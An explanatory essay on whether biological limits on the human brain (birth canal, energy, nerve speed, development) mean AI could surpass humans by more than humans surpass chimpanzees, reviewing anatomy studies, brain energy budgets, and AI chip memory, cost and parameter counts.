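# Biological limits on the human brain and how far AI could exceed them

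## The argument that the ape comparison understates AI

Several writers conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass humans by more than humans surpassed chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are, with bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans. Their brains follow the same general plan as the human brain and are between a quarter and a third of its size, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Human intelligence evolved under constraints of anatomy, energy, nerve speed and development. Computers don't have to fit inside a skull, be born or grow up, so on this view the difference between what chimpanzees and humans can do understates how far AI could exceed humans.

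The claim bears on whether AI would level off near human ability or go on to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. It concerns how capable one mind or system could become, not how many copies of it a company could run.

### Chimpanzees and humans

An adult human's brain has a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres and an adult chimpanzee's roughly 400, a ratio of about 3.4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives three and a half in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human brains are "around four times the size of chimpanzees'". The difference matters little, because brain size varies a good deal among healthy adults of each species.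 Comparing averages gives about three and a half, while comparing a large-brained human with a smallish chimpanzee gives four or more.

According to *Hostages* (2026), a paper on whether machines can substitute for human thinking, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The number of neurons in primate brains grows roughly in proportion to brain volume, which implies that a chimpanzee has between 20 and 30 billion.

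Sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours, and African elephants have more neurons in total than we do. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) reports that the human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our body weight, and that it stands out for the number of neurons in its cortex, the folded outer layer. Raw brain volume is therefore a fair measure only between close relatives, which is why the argument compares humans with chimpanzees rather than whales.

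The human brain has three or four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but the two species differ far more in what they have achieved. Chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most and use sticks and stones as tools, while there are more than eight billion humans. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), cites the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of human control over the environment. The comparison is not quite even, though, because brain volume is measured in an individual, while a particle collider is the work of thousands of people drawing on recorded knowledge.

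### Four limits

Biology limits the human brain in several ways. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so a larger brain makes birth harder. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's energy, which human ancestors had to find as food. Its signals are slow compared with those in electronics. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second or less, and a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second on Bostrom's figures, so the brain can perform few sequential steps each second. Humans also take most of two decades to mature, and each child starts learning from scratch.

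Much of the dispute is over which of the four limits were binding, and when. A limit was binding if it stopped brain growth, so that relaxing it alone would have let brains grow larger. If scarce food had already stopped brains from growing, for example, wider hips would have changed nothing, even if hip width was also a real limit.

### What AI models are

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeating a cycle over an enormous body of examples. In each cycle, the program makes a prediction, and a procedure measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model is trained on text, which it reads and writes in tokens, units about the size of a short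 word or part of one. Running a model means using it after training, with the parameters fixed. The model takes in tokens and produces new ones one at a time, each depending on those before it.

Engineers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is a total in FLOP, and a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second. As a rule of thumb, running a network that uses all its parameters on every token takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the error has to be traced back through the whole network. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP to process a token, and about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on three trillion tokens. Text collections have reached that size, according to *From AGI to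 ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report also estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

People often compare parameters to synapses. *Hostages* puts the largest networks at between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, at least a hundred times fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. The comparison is loose because synapses keep changing, while parameters stop changing once training ends.

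### The premises

Different authors assemble the argument differently, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A modest change in brains brought vast power. Bostrom's version is that "minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences". He also points to the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, people with no giant civilisation to lean on, as a sign that individual minds account for much of the difference. Evidence that young children, before any schooling, already reason far better than adult chimpanzees would help. Evidence that a human without inherited knowledge does little better than an ape would hurt badly. There is also a problem with the word "modest". Yudkowsky thinks the differences between the two species are mostly in the brain's algorithms, because the size of an organ can change quickly under selection, and if multiplying an early hominid's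 brain by four had been enough, the road to *Homo sapiens* would have been much shorter. A fourfold change in volume may have come with a large change in design.

2. Evolution made human brains under tight limits. Signs that brains grew until they ran into a wall, such as mothers dying in childbirth or bodies starving other organs to feed the head, would support this. The contrary finding would be that brains stopped growing because more brain no longer paid, and here it matters what kind of payment one means. Yudkowsky separates the thinking that extra brain tissue buys from the surviving children that extra thinking buys; the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. If extra tissue had stopped improving thought, the argument is in trouble. If better thought had merely stopped producing more descendants, there could be plenty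 of room above us that natural selection had no reason to explore.

3. AI does not share those limits. This is the easiest of the four to check. Supercomputers fill warehouses, and Genewein and colleagues list further differences that grow with more computing power, among them faster input and output, larger working memory and exact copying of everything a system has learned. But AI has limits of its own in chips, electricity and data, and the same report cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A stranger possibility, which the report credits to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, is that some human limits were useful: because people can exchange so little information per second, they have to build compact models of the world and of each other, and a machine with a wide channel may never need to. If he is right, lifting a limit could remove one of the causes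 of intelligence.

4. Added resources bring added capability. The main support comes from scaling laws, measured regularities linking a model's error to its size, its training data and its training compute. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over a limited range and note cases where simple versions break down. They leave open how far a lower error turns into abilities that smaller models lack. A curve that flattened a little above the best human performance, across many fields and despite more compute, would sink the premise.

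5. Therefore the chimpanzee-human gap is a floor for what AI could gain over humans.

The strength of the last step depends on arithmetic that authors rarely write down. Suppose that the whole chimpanzee-human gap came from multiplying a mind's resources by 3.5, and that capability grows with the logarithm of resources, which is a case of steeply diminishing returns. Every further multiplication by 3.5 then adds the same amount of capability. A system with 3.5 times human resources would be one gap above us, a system with about 12 times would be two gaps above, and a system with a thousand times would be five and a half gaps above. The ape comparison therefore still gives a lower bound under diminishing returns, as long as hardware keeps multiplying.

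The argument fails if the curve levels off. It also weakens quickly if resources account for only a small part of the gap between apes and humans. Suppose they produced a tenth of the gap, and better wiring and shared knowledge produced the rest. On the same logarithmic curve, resources alone would then have to grow by a factor of 3.5 to the tenth power, or around 276,000, to add another gap of the same size. This figure only illustrates how sensitive the inference is, since nobody has a scale for measuring C. The argument depends less on how large a computer people can build than on how much of the human advantage came from the kind of thing a larger computer supplies.

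### Who has argued it

The idea that machines could surpass humans is older than the ape comparison. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper took up Good's question and drew on human evolution for evidence. He argues that people could not use their gains from farming, science and computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make equivalent improvements to itself. He is more cautious about brain size than later retellings suggest. He writes that the fourfold difference in size "tells us very little", and that the fossil record supports only the qualitative finding that larger brains remained a net advantage as hominid algorithms improved.

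Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form a year later. He compares the achievements of humans and other apes, then argues that the "far greater changes in computing resources and architecture" open to machines will "probably" have even more profound consequences. His chapter distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective one combines many smaller minds, and a quality one does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Only quality superintelligence depends on the animal comparison. A machine could think like a human at a thousand times the speed without being to us as we are to chimpanzees, at least in Bostrom's sense.

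Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) applies the ape comparison to learning from others. Ngo accepts that the human ability to pass on knowledge led to civilisation, but argues that AI systems could exceed humans at this skill by more than humans exceed chimpanzees. This weakens the objection from culture, but it requires separate evidence that machines would learn from one another that well. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim. He lists the brain's constraints, including cell count, energy, communication speed, memory and the reliability of its parts, and infers that systems without them could very likely reason much better than people do, though he doesn't estimate how much better.

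*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that brains are nowhere near the limits of physics and that machines could get close to those limits. It also argues that small advantages compound, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other groups with no difference in brain size or architecture. This example weakens the ape comparison as much as it supports it. If groups with the same brains can differ so much in power, then power is a poor measure of brains, and much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans may come from something other than their brains.

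Versions of the contrast now appear in machine learning papers that aren't about apes. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the brain's chemical energy supply and slow nerve conduction as reasons not to treat the brain as a benchmark. It also compares a program that learns word associations from a billion words in under ten minutes with a child, who needs years. This overstates the program's advantage, because the child spends those years learning to understand and speak, which a table of word associations does not do.

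### Opposing positions

The main objections are these:

- Cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations because people learn from one another, made most of the gap, so the argument credits brains with the work of societies.
- Humans have crossed a threshold of generality beyond which any thinkable thing is thinkable, if slowly. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the same supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, replies that generality comes in degrees.
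- Intelligence is no single linear quantity, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, so excellence at one kind of task does not license a forecast about the rest.
- Each equal step in performance costs exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky calls the result an "intelligence fizzle" and says he knows of nobody who has defended it seriously at length.
- AI is a "normal technology", in the phrase of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects on the scale of the internet or the smartphone.
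- Experiments run in real time, building things takes energy and materials, and some problems defeat any computer, so a far more intelligent system might still achieve only somewhat more.

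## Brain size, the skull and the birth canal

Studies of anatomy, walking and fossils support the claim that birth limits the size of a newborn's head. However, most brain growth happens after birth, and there is no good evidence that a wider pelvis alone would have given adults larger brains. This is a weaker claim than the best-known explanation for the size of the human brain, which is that a larger head would not fit through the mother's pelvis.

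### The obstetrical dilemma

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the conflict between large heads and narrow hips the obstetrical dilemma. Human ancestors began walking on two legs at least four million years ago, and Washburn argued that this favoured a small, compact pelvis. Much later their brains grew, and so did their newborns' heads. A wide pelvis made birth safer, while a narrow one was supposed to make walking easier, so natural selection favoured both. Washburn proposed that humans resolved the conflict by giving birth early, while the baby's head was still small enough to pass through the pelvis, and leaving more of the brain's growth until after birth.

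Human newborns fit this account. *Take it to the limit*, a paper on the timing of human birth, reports that their brains are 28% of the size of their mothers' brains, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. Human newborns also cannot cling to a parent as young apes do. The birth canal is tight too. It is widest from side to side at the top and from front to back at the bottom, so many babies have to turn on the way down. Women in nearly every culture have help during labour.

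Washburn's account explains why newborns are helpless and have small heads. The argument about AI also requires that adults would have had larger brains if hips had been wider, which is not part of his account.

### Hip width and the cost of walking

The dilemma depends on the claim that wider hips make the hip muscles work harder during walking. When a walker stands on one leg, body weight tends to tip the pelvis towards the unsupported side, and muscles on the outside of the hip hold it level. The force they need is F = G × R / r, where G is the force of the ground on the leg, r is the distance from the hip joint to the line along which the muscles pull, and R is the distance from the joint to the line of the ground force. The standard model assumes that the ground force points straight up through the middle of the body, which makes R half the distance between the two hip joints. In this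 model, wider hips increase R, so the muscles need more force and use more energy.

*A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans* (Warrener, Lewton and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 41 recreational runners aged 20 to 35. The researchers measured the runners' oxygen use as they walked at 1.5 metres per second and ran at 2.5 on a treadmill. They also scanned the pelvis and legs of 26 of them and recorded the force of their footfalls, so that they could calculate R instead of assuming it. R had almost no relation to hip width. Hip width accounted for 1.7% of the variation in the energy used for walking and 0.3% for running, neither distinguishable from chance. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram per metre when walking and men 2.14. Women's hip muscles used about 35% more energy than men's, but these muscles account for only 6% of the energy used in walking and 10% in running,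 so total energy use was about the same.

This does not prove that people with wider hips use no extra energy to walk. The spacing of the hip joints varied little in the sample, with a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres, and only 25 people supplied complete walking data. The line that Warrener and colleagues fitted to those data slopes upwards and, taken at face value, implies that hips 3 centimetres wider would raise the energy used in walking by about 9%. The slope may well be due to chance, but a sample this small cannot rule out an increase that would matter over thousands of generations.

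In *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) note that a sample of recreational runners leaves out people whose hips make running hard. Their reanalysis of the same data found that energy use rose weakly with hip width among the women. *Hip width and metabolic energy expenditure of abductor muscles* extended the test to slower and faster walking and again found no detectable effect on energy use. Grunstra and colleagues also reanalysed its data, 348 trials from 23 women, and found a weak rise that remained after they allowed for body mass, height and speed. *Testing the limits* examined pelves 20 to 40% wider than normal and found that energy use rose, but by less than it ordinarily differs between people. That is a lenient standard, because selection can act on an average difference much smaller than the spread within a population.

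A much larger sample also suggests that a wider pelvis has disadvantages. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Xu, Kun and colleagues measured the pelves of about 31,000 people from X-ray scans in UK Biobank, a British health database, and searched for genes that affect them. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* reports, in its summary of the UK Biobank findings, that genetic differences explain 25 to 40% of the variation in the dimensions of the birth canal. People with wider canals tended to walk more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip. Narrower canals went with more obstructed labour but fewer pelvic floor disorders, in which the muscles that hold up the bladder and womb weaken. Xu, Kun and colleagues also found a genetic correlation between wide canals and wide heads, so mothers likely to bear large-headed babies are somewhat better equipped to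 deliver them. These are correlations, and walking more slowly is not the same as using more energy to walk, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that a wider pelvis has no disadvantages.

Selection against a wider birth canal may come from the need to support the pelvic floor rather than from walking. Grunstra and colleagues give pelvic floor disorders as much weight as locomotion, because a larger canal raises the risk of these disorders, which could be disabling or fatal before modern medicine. *The evolution of pelvic canal shape and rotational birth in humans* explains the canal's twisted shape as a compromise among childbirth, pelvic floor support and upright posture. Washburn could therefore have been right that selection acted against wider hips but wrong about the energy used in walking.

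### The metabolic account of birth timing

Washburn's last step, that human babies are born early, is also hard to reconcile with the length of human pregnancy, which is 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, compared 21 primate species and found that human pregnancy is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body mass. A human newborn's brain is also 47% larger than a newborn gorilla's, and is small only relative to the adult human brain.

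Dunsworth and colleagues propose that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can provide. People can sustain an energy output of about 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate for long periods. Pregnant women reach twice the resting rate by the sixth month, and the fetus's energy needs keep growing exponentially. By their account, even one more month of pregnancy would probably take the mother past her limit.

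They also calculated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for a human baby to be born with a brain as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's, which is about 40% of adult size. They estimated that the baby's brain would be 640 cubic centimetres and its head 11 to 12 centimetres across. Newborns actually have brains of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres and heads about 9 centimetres across, so the birth canal would have to be up to 3 centimetres wider, and some women's already are. The 640 figure is high, because it is 40% of 1,600 cubic centimetres and the average adult brain is nearer 1,350. At 40% of the average, the newborn's brain would be 540 cubic centimetres and the pelvis would have to widen even less.

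The metabolic account has critics too. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that mothers reach their energy ceiling while nursing, not during pregnancy, and that this ceiling began to limit brain size only after brains had grown a good deal. But if Dunsworth and colleagues are even partly right, the canal was not what limited the newborn's brain, because the mother could not have fed a larger one.

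### Why dangerous births persist

*Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) shows that deaths in childbirth could arise without much selection pressure for larger heads, so these deaths are not necessarily evidence that brains grew until they reached a limit.

Larger newborns survive better, and a narrower canal reduces the risk of pelvic floor disorders, so the chance of leaving descendants rises slowly as the fit between head and canal gets tighter. It drops sharply once the head is too big to pass. The fit varies between pregnancies along a bell curve. Selection can shift the average, but some pregnancies will always lie far from it. The best average for the population as a whole is therefore tight enough that in some pregnancies the head is too big to pass.

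In a simplified version, each standard deviation of tighter fit adds a fraction s to reproductive success, measured against success right at the edge, and success beyond the edge is zero. If the average pregnancy lies m standard deviations short of the edge, average success is greatest when φ(m) / Φ(m) = s, where φ(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at m and Φ(m) is the share of pregnancies on the safe side. When s is 7%, m is about 1.9 and about 3% of births are obstructed. When s is 2%, the share is 0.7%. A modest advantage for large babies or narrow hips is therefore enough to keep obstructed labour going indefinitely, even if larger brains bring no advantage.

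The model also predicts that the curve will drift towards the edge, because Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. SAPIENS's *A New Influence on Human Evolution* reports an estimate that mismatches between head and pelvis have risen from 3% of births to between 3.3 and 3.6%. A 2026 paper by Watson and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing Swiss birth records from 1896 to 1939 with French ones from 2011 to 2013. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), an announcement from a research institute whose president co-wrote the paper, says the data support the model. But the records come from different countries with very different diets, and better-fed mothers have bigger babies, so food could explain a change over about four generations as easily as genes could.

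### Births in other primates

In 2024, Webb, Haeusler and colleagues used three-dimensional birth simulations to challenge the idea that apes and monkeys have easy births because they avoid the human conflict between upright walking and large brains. The average gap between the fetal head and the pelvic bones, allowing for soft tissue, was as small in chimpanzees as in humans, according to the University of Zurich's *Birth*. The researchers argue that the tight fit between head and pelvis developed gradually over primate evolution, and that the main difficulty in human birth is the twist in the canal, not its width.

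Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues disagree with Webb's team about chimpanzees in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026). They compared the size of the entrance to the birth canal in 130 females of 29 species with the size of newborns' heads. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, while chimpanzees had room to spare. Webb's team had measured further down, near the end of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. The human sacrum tilts during labour and adds 1 to 2 centimetres there, but nobody knows how much it moves in chimpanzees. The entrance is a more rigid ring, so it is a safer place to compare species, though it may not be the tightest point.

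Birth is a much tighter fit in some other primates than in humans. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head has almost twice the area of the opening it must pass through. The babies come out face first, which presents a smaller area, and the mother's pelvic joints loosen so much during labour that the opening doubles. Infant deaths are common, but the species survives. Species can evidently evolve ways to deliver young whose heads are larger than the birth canal, although human pelvic joints move much less.

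### Growth after birth

The human brain grows from 350 or 400 cubic centimetres at birth to about 1,350 in adulthood, so whatever limits the size of a newborn's head acts on less than a third of the adult brain's volume. The skull does not stop this growth, because a baby's skull is a set of plates with soft seams that spread as the brain expands. A larger adult brain could therefore come from a larger brain at birth or from more growth afterwards.

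If the adult brain doubled to 2,700 cubic centimetres, the newborn's brain could double too. Diameter increases with the cube root of volume, so a head with twice the volume is only 26% wider, and a 9-centimetre head would become about 11.3 centimetres wide. That is a large change for a human pelvis, but smaller than the widening that Dunsworth and colleagues thought possible. Alternatively, the newborn's brain could stay the same size and grow for longer or faster after birth. It would then be 14% of its adult size at birth. The birth canal would not have to change, but parents would have to feed and carry an even more helpless child.

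Early human relatives may have been giving birth to neurologically immature babies before brains tripled in size. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* modelled births in australopithecines, upright walkers with brains about a third the size of ours. Their pelvises were probably too small to deliver newborns whose brains had reached the share of adult size usual in great apes. If so, giving birth to immature babies did not prevent brains from later tripling. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst* interprets the fossils differently and dates the human pattern of brain growth to millions of years after upright walking began, so the timing remains uncertain.

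Neanderthals are the clearest sign that the present human average of 1,350 cubic centimetres is not a ceiling. Their brains averaged between 1,400 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, and one skull, from Amud in Israel, held about 1,740. They were heavier than we are, so part of the extra volume may simply reflect their larger bodies. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* found that Neanderthal women, like women today, had larger birth canals than men of their own kind, probably because they too bore large-brained babies. Healthy adults today range from about 1,000 to 1,700 cubic centimetres. Since the pelvis can already deliver children who grow brains of 1,700, it is not what keeps the average at 1,350. Yudkowsky has raised this doubt himself, noting that people with larger heads than average already exist and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

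Human brains may have become smaller recently. In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls to find when the trend in brain size changed. They found that brain size began increasing faster 2.1 million years ago and again 1.5 million years ago, then declined within the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people needed smaller brains once they could store knowledge in writing and share decisions with a large group. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same data, found no decline, and concluded that human brain size has been stable for 30,000 years and perhaps for 300,000. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, leaving few from the period of the supposed decline. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that only the date and the cause are in doubt.

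A real decline in brain size would count against the idea that brains had reached a hard limit, since shrinking to ease birth makes sense only if the lost tissue was of little value to its owners. Three hundred thousand years without change would fit a hard limit, but it would fit equally well if larger brains had stopped leading to more descendants. Skulls alone cannot show which explanation is right.

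### Memory, bandwidth and the cost of a large model

Unlike a baby's head, an AI model doesn't have to fit through a pelvis, but its parameters must fit in fast memory right beside the processor, and each chip has a limited amount. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes. Its successor, the B200, has up to 192. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, or six B200s.

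Engineers can spread a model over as many chips as they like. Storing a model with 100 trillion parameters, the low estimate for the number of synapses in a brain, would take about 520 B200 chips, and storing one with 1,000 trillion would take about 5,200. The largest computing clusters contain more than 100,000 chips, so storage does not prevent engineers from building a model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

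Moving a model's parameters is harder than storing them. A model that uses all its parameters has to read them all from memory to produce each token. A B200 chip reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading its full 192 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, and a model that fills its chips can produce about 40 tokens a second in any one conversation. Chips work in parallel, so a larger model runs at roughly the same speed, but the number of chips and the bill grow in proportion to its size. Serving many users at once spreads the cost, because one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them.

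The chips must also exchange results. Nvidia sells racks of 72 connected chips, each of which can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. Connections between racks are typically 10 to 40 times slower. A rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, some of which must hold the data the model keeps for each conversation in progress. Developers can build models that need more than one rack, but these are slower and harder to run efficiently.

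OpenAI was able to train GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model for chat, but the extra size did not add enough to justify the cost of running it. When OpenAI released the model in February 2025, it charged developers $75 for every million tokens the model read and $150 for every million it wrote, 30 and 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. In April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers in July because a newer model did similar or better work at a much lower cost.

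Cost therefore limits the size of AI models, as the skull limits the size of brains. It does so gradually, just as the disadvantages of wide hips and helpless babies probably limited brain size. AI hardware has grown much faster, however. Memory per chip more than doubled in about two years, between the H100 and the B200, while human ancestors' brains took more than two million years to triple in size. Whether developers use the extra memory for larger models depends on how much better those models would be and whether there is enough data to train them.

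### Parameters and synapses

Companies that release their models for others to run usually publish parameter counts, but those that keep their models closed rarely do. Some recent designs use only part of the network for each token to reduce how much memory a chip has to read.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (US), 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
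| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US), 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China), 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China), 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta (US), announced 2025 | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion |

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count but kept the model closed. Over five years, the total number of parameters in these models rose elevenfold, while the number used for each token rose by less than two thirds and in several cases fell. A brain has 50 to 500 times as many synapses as the largest model in the table has parameters.

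That ratio does not measure how far AI has to grow, because synapses and parameters have different functions. They do store similar amounts of information. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of rat brain using electron microscopy and could distinguish about 26 sizes of synapse, which amounts to 4.7 bits per synapse. Engineers commonly store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits and can often reduce that to 4 with little loss.

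A synapse does more than a parameter, which only multiplies its input. The effect of a synapse also depends on when it was last active, where it lies on the neuron's branches and what neighbouring synapses are doing. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. This suggests that one neuron is computationally comparable to a small network, and that counting each synapse as one parameter underestimates the brain's computing capacity.

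Other differences let a network do more with each parameter than the brain does with each synapse. A network applies the same parameters to every word in a document or every patch of an image, whereas the brain needs a separate set of synapses to detect edges at each place in the visual field. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which plays a large part in coordinating movement, a task a language model doesn't have. Most neurons are also silent at any given moment, so the brain uses few of its synapses at once.

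Brains and language models also differ in their training. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2023 that language models know far more than any one person, with about a hundredth as many connections. He took this as a sign that their training procedure might be better than the brain's at packing knowledge into connections. But a large model reads trillions of words, while a person hears and reads perhaps a billion in a lifetime. A model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses might do far better than a person. If there were too little data to train it, though, it might do hardly better than a model a tenth of its size.

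## The energy budget of brains and of AI systems

Energy is more likely than the size of the pelvis to have limited the human brain. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or 17 to 20 watts. AI developers can buy tens of millions of times as much power. However, chips probably need far more energy than neurons to do the same amount of computing, so AI's advantage in computing is smaller than its advantage in power.

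### Where the 20 watts go

Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane push sodium ions out and pull potassium ions in, which leaves the inside of the cell at a slightly negative voltage. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and a brief pulse of voltage called a spike travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the cell's output. At each synapse, the spike may release a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron, so ions flow there too. The pumps then move the ions back. They run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and use at least half of the brain's energy.

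In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated how much energy each step of signalling uses in rodents. They attributed 47% of the energy used for signalling to spikes and 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving neurons. But they based their figure for the energy of a spike on the squid giant axon, which, as *Synapses* explains, wastes energy because sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions at the same time. Mammalian neurons avoid most of this waste, and the sodium that enters them during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.

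Newer estimates therefore give synapses the largest share of the brain's energy. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, put synaptic transmission at 49% of the energy used in grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Spikes take 9%, and keeping silent neurons charged takes 20%. Most of the rest goes to recycling transmitter, moving calcium and general upkeep. Concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%.

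Moving information takes more energy than processing it. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives cortical totals of 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

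### Why few neurons can fire at once

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated how often neurons in the human cortex could fire on the energy they receive. He calculated that one spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, because it affects thousands of synapses. By his estimate, upkeep and keeping every cell charged leave only about 13% of the cortex's energy for spikes, enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 times per second.

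A neuron sending a strong signal fires at about 50 spikes per second. The energy budget supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, so only one neuron in 312 could fire at that rate, even if all the others were silent. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

Lennie relied partly on an older, inflated estimate of the energy a spike uses, so the true average firing rate is probably higher. When he made several of his assumptions more generous at once, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. Even then, most of the cortex must be quiet at any moment. Lennie suggests this is one reason for attention, which would direct a fixed supply of energy to the regions that need it.

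His figures also imply that ten times as many spikes would require only a little more than twice the cortex's present energy supply, because most of that energy goes to upkeep. The cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, so the increase would be about 10 watts, or roughly 200 kilocalories a day. Either food was scarce enough for the extra energy to matter, or additional spikes would have improved thinking very little.

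Measurements of synapses suggest that scarce energy has limited how much information the brain transmits. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Larger currents would have carried more information, but the currents the neurons produce carry the most information per unit of energy. Natural selection apparently favoured saving energy over transmitting more information. These synapses relay sensory signals, however, and nobody has shown that the circuits used for reasoning make the same trade-off.

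### How human ancestors fed a larger brain

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans. She found that the energy used per neuron varied by only 40%, so a brain's energy use rises roughly in line with its number of neurons. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a human, which implies that its brain uses about 7 watts. The human brain uses about 13 watts more, or about 270 additional kilocalories a day.

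In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation called the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Humans seemed to use no more energy at rest than other mammals of the same size, so Aiello and Wheeler reasoned that some other organ must have shrunk to offset the brain's energy use. A typical 65-kilogram primate would have a brain of about 450 grams and a gut of about 1,900 grams, whereas humans have a brain of about 1,300 grams and a gut of about 1,100. Gut tissue uses nearly as much energy per kilogram as brain tissue, and the smaller gut saved about 9.5 watts, which matched the extra energy the larger brain used. A smaller gut would have required food that was easier to digest, such as meat.

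Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested the idea in 2011 by weighing the organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for body mass excluding fat, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. Those species tended to carry less fat, which suggests that large brains and fat reserves are alternative ways of surviving a food shortage. The result contradicts a general trade-off between brain and gut size in mammals, but human ancestors may still have lost gut tissue as their diet improved.

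A second proposal is that the time available for feeding limits brain size. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 how long primates of different sizes would have to feed each day to support their bodies and neurons on raw food. They estimated that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day and concluded that modern humans would have to feed for more than nine hours a day. Great apes already forage for up to eight hours a day, and their brains use about 9% of their calories, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available, removed this limit about 1.5 million years ago and allowed brains to grow from around 40 billion neurons to 86 billion.

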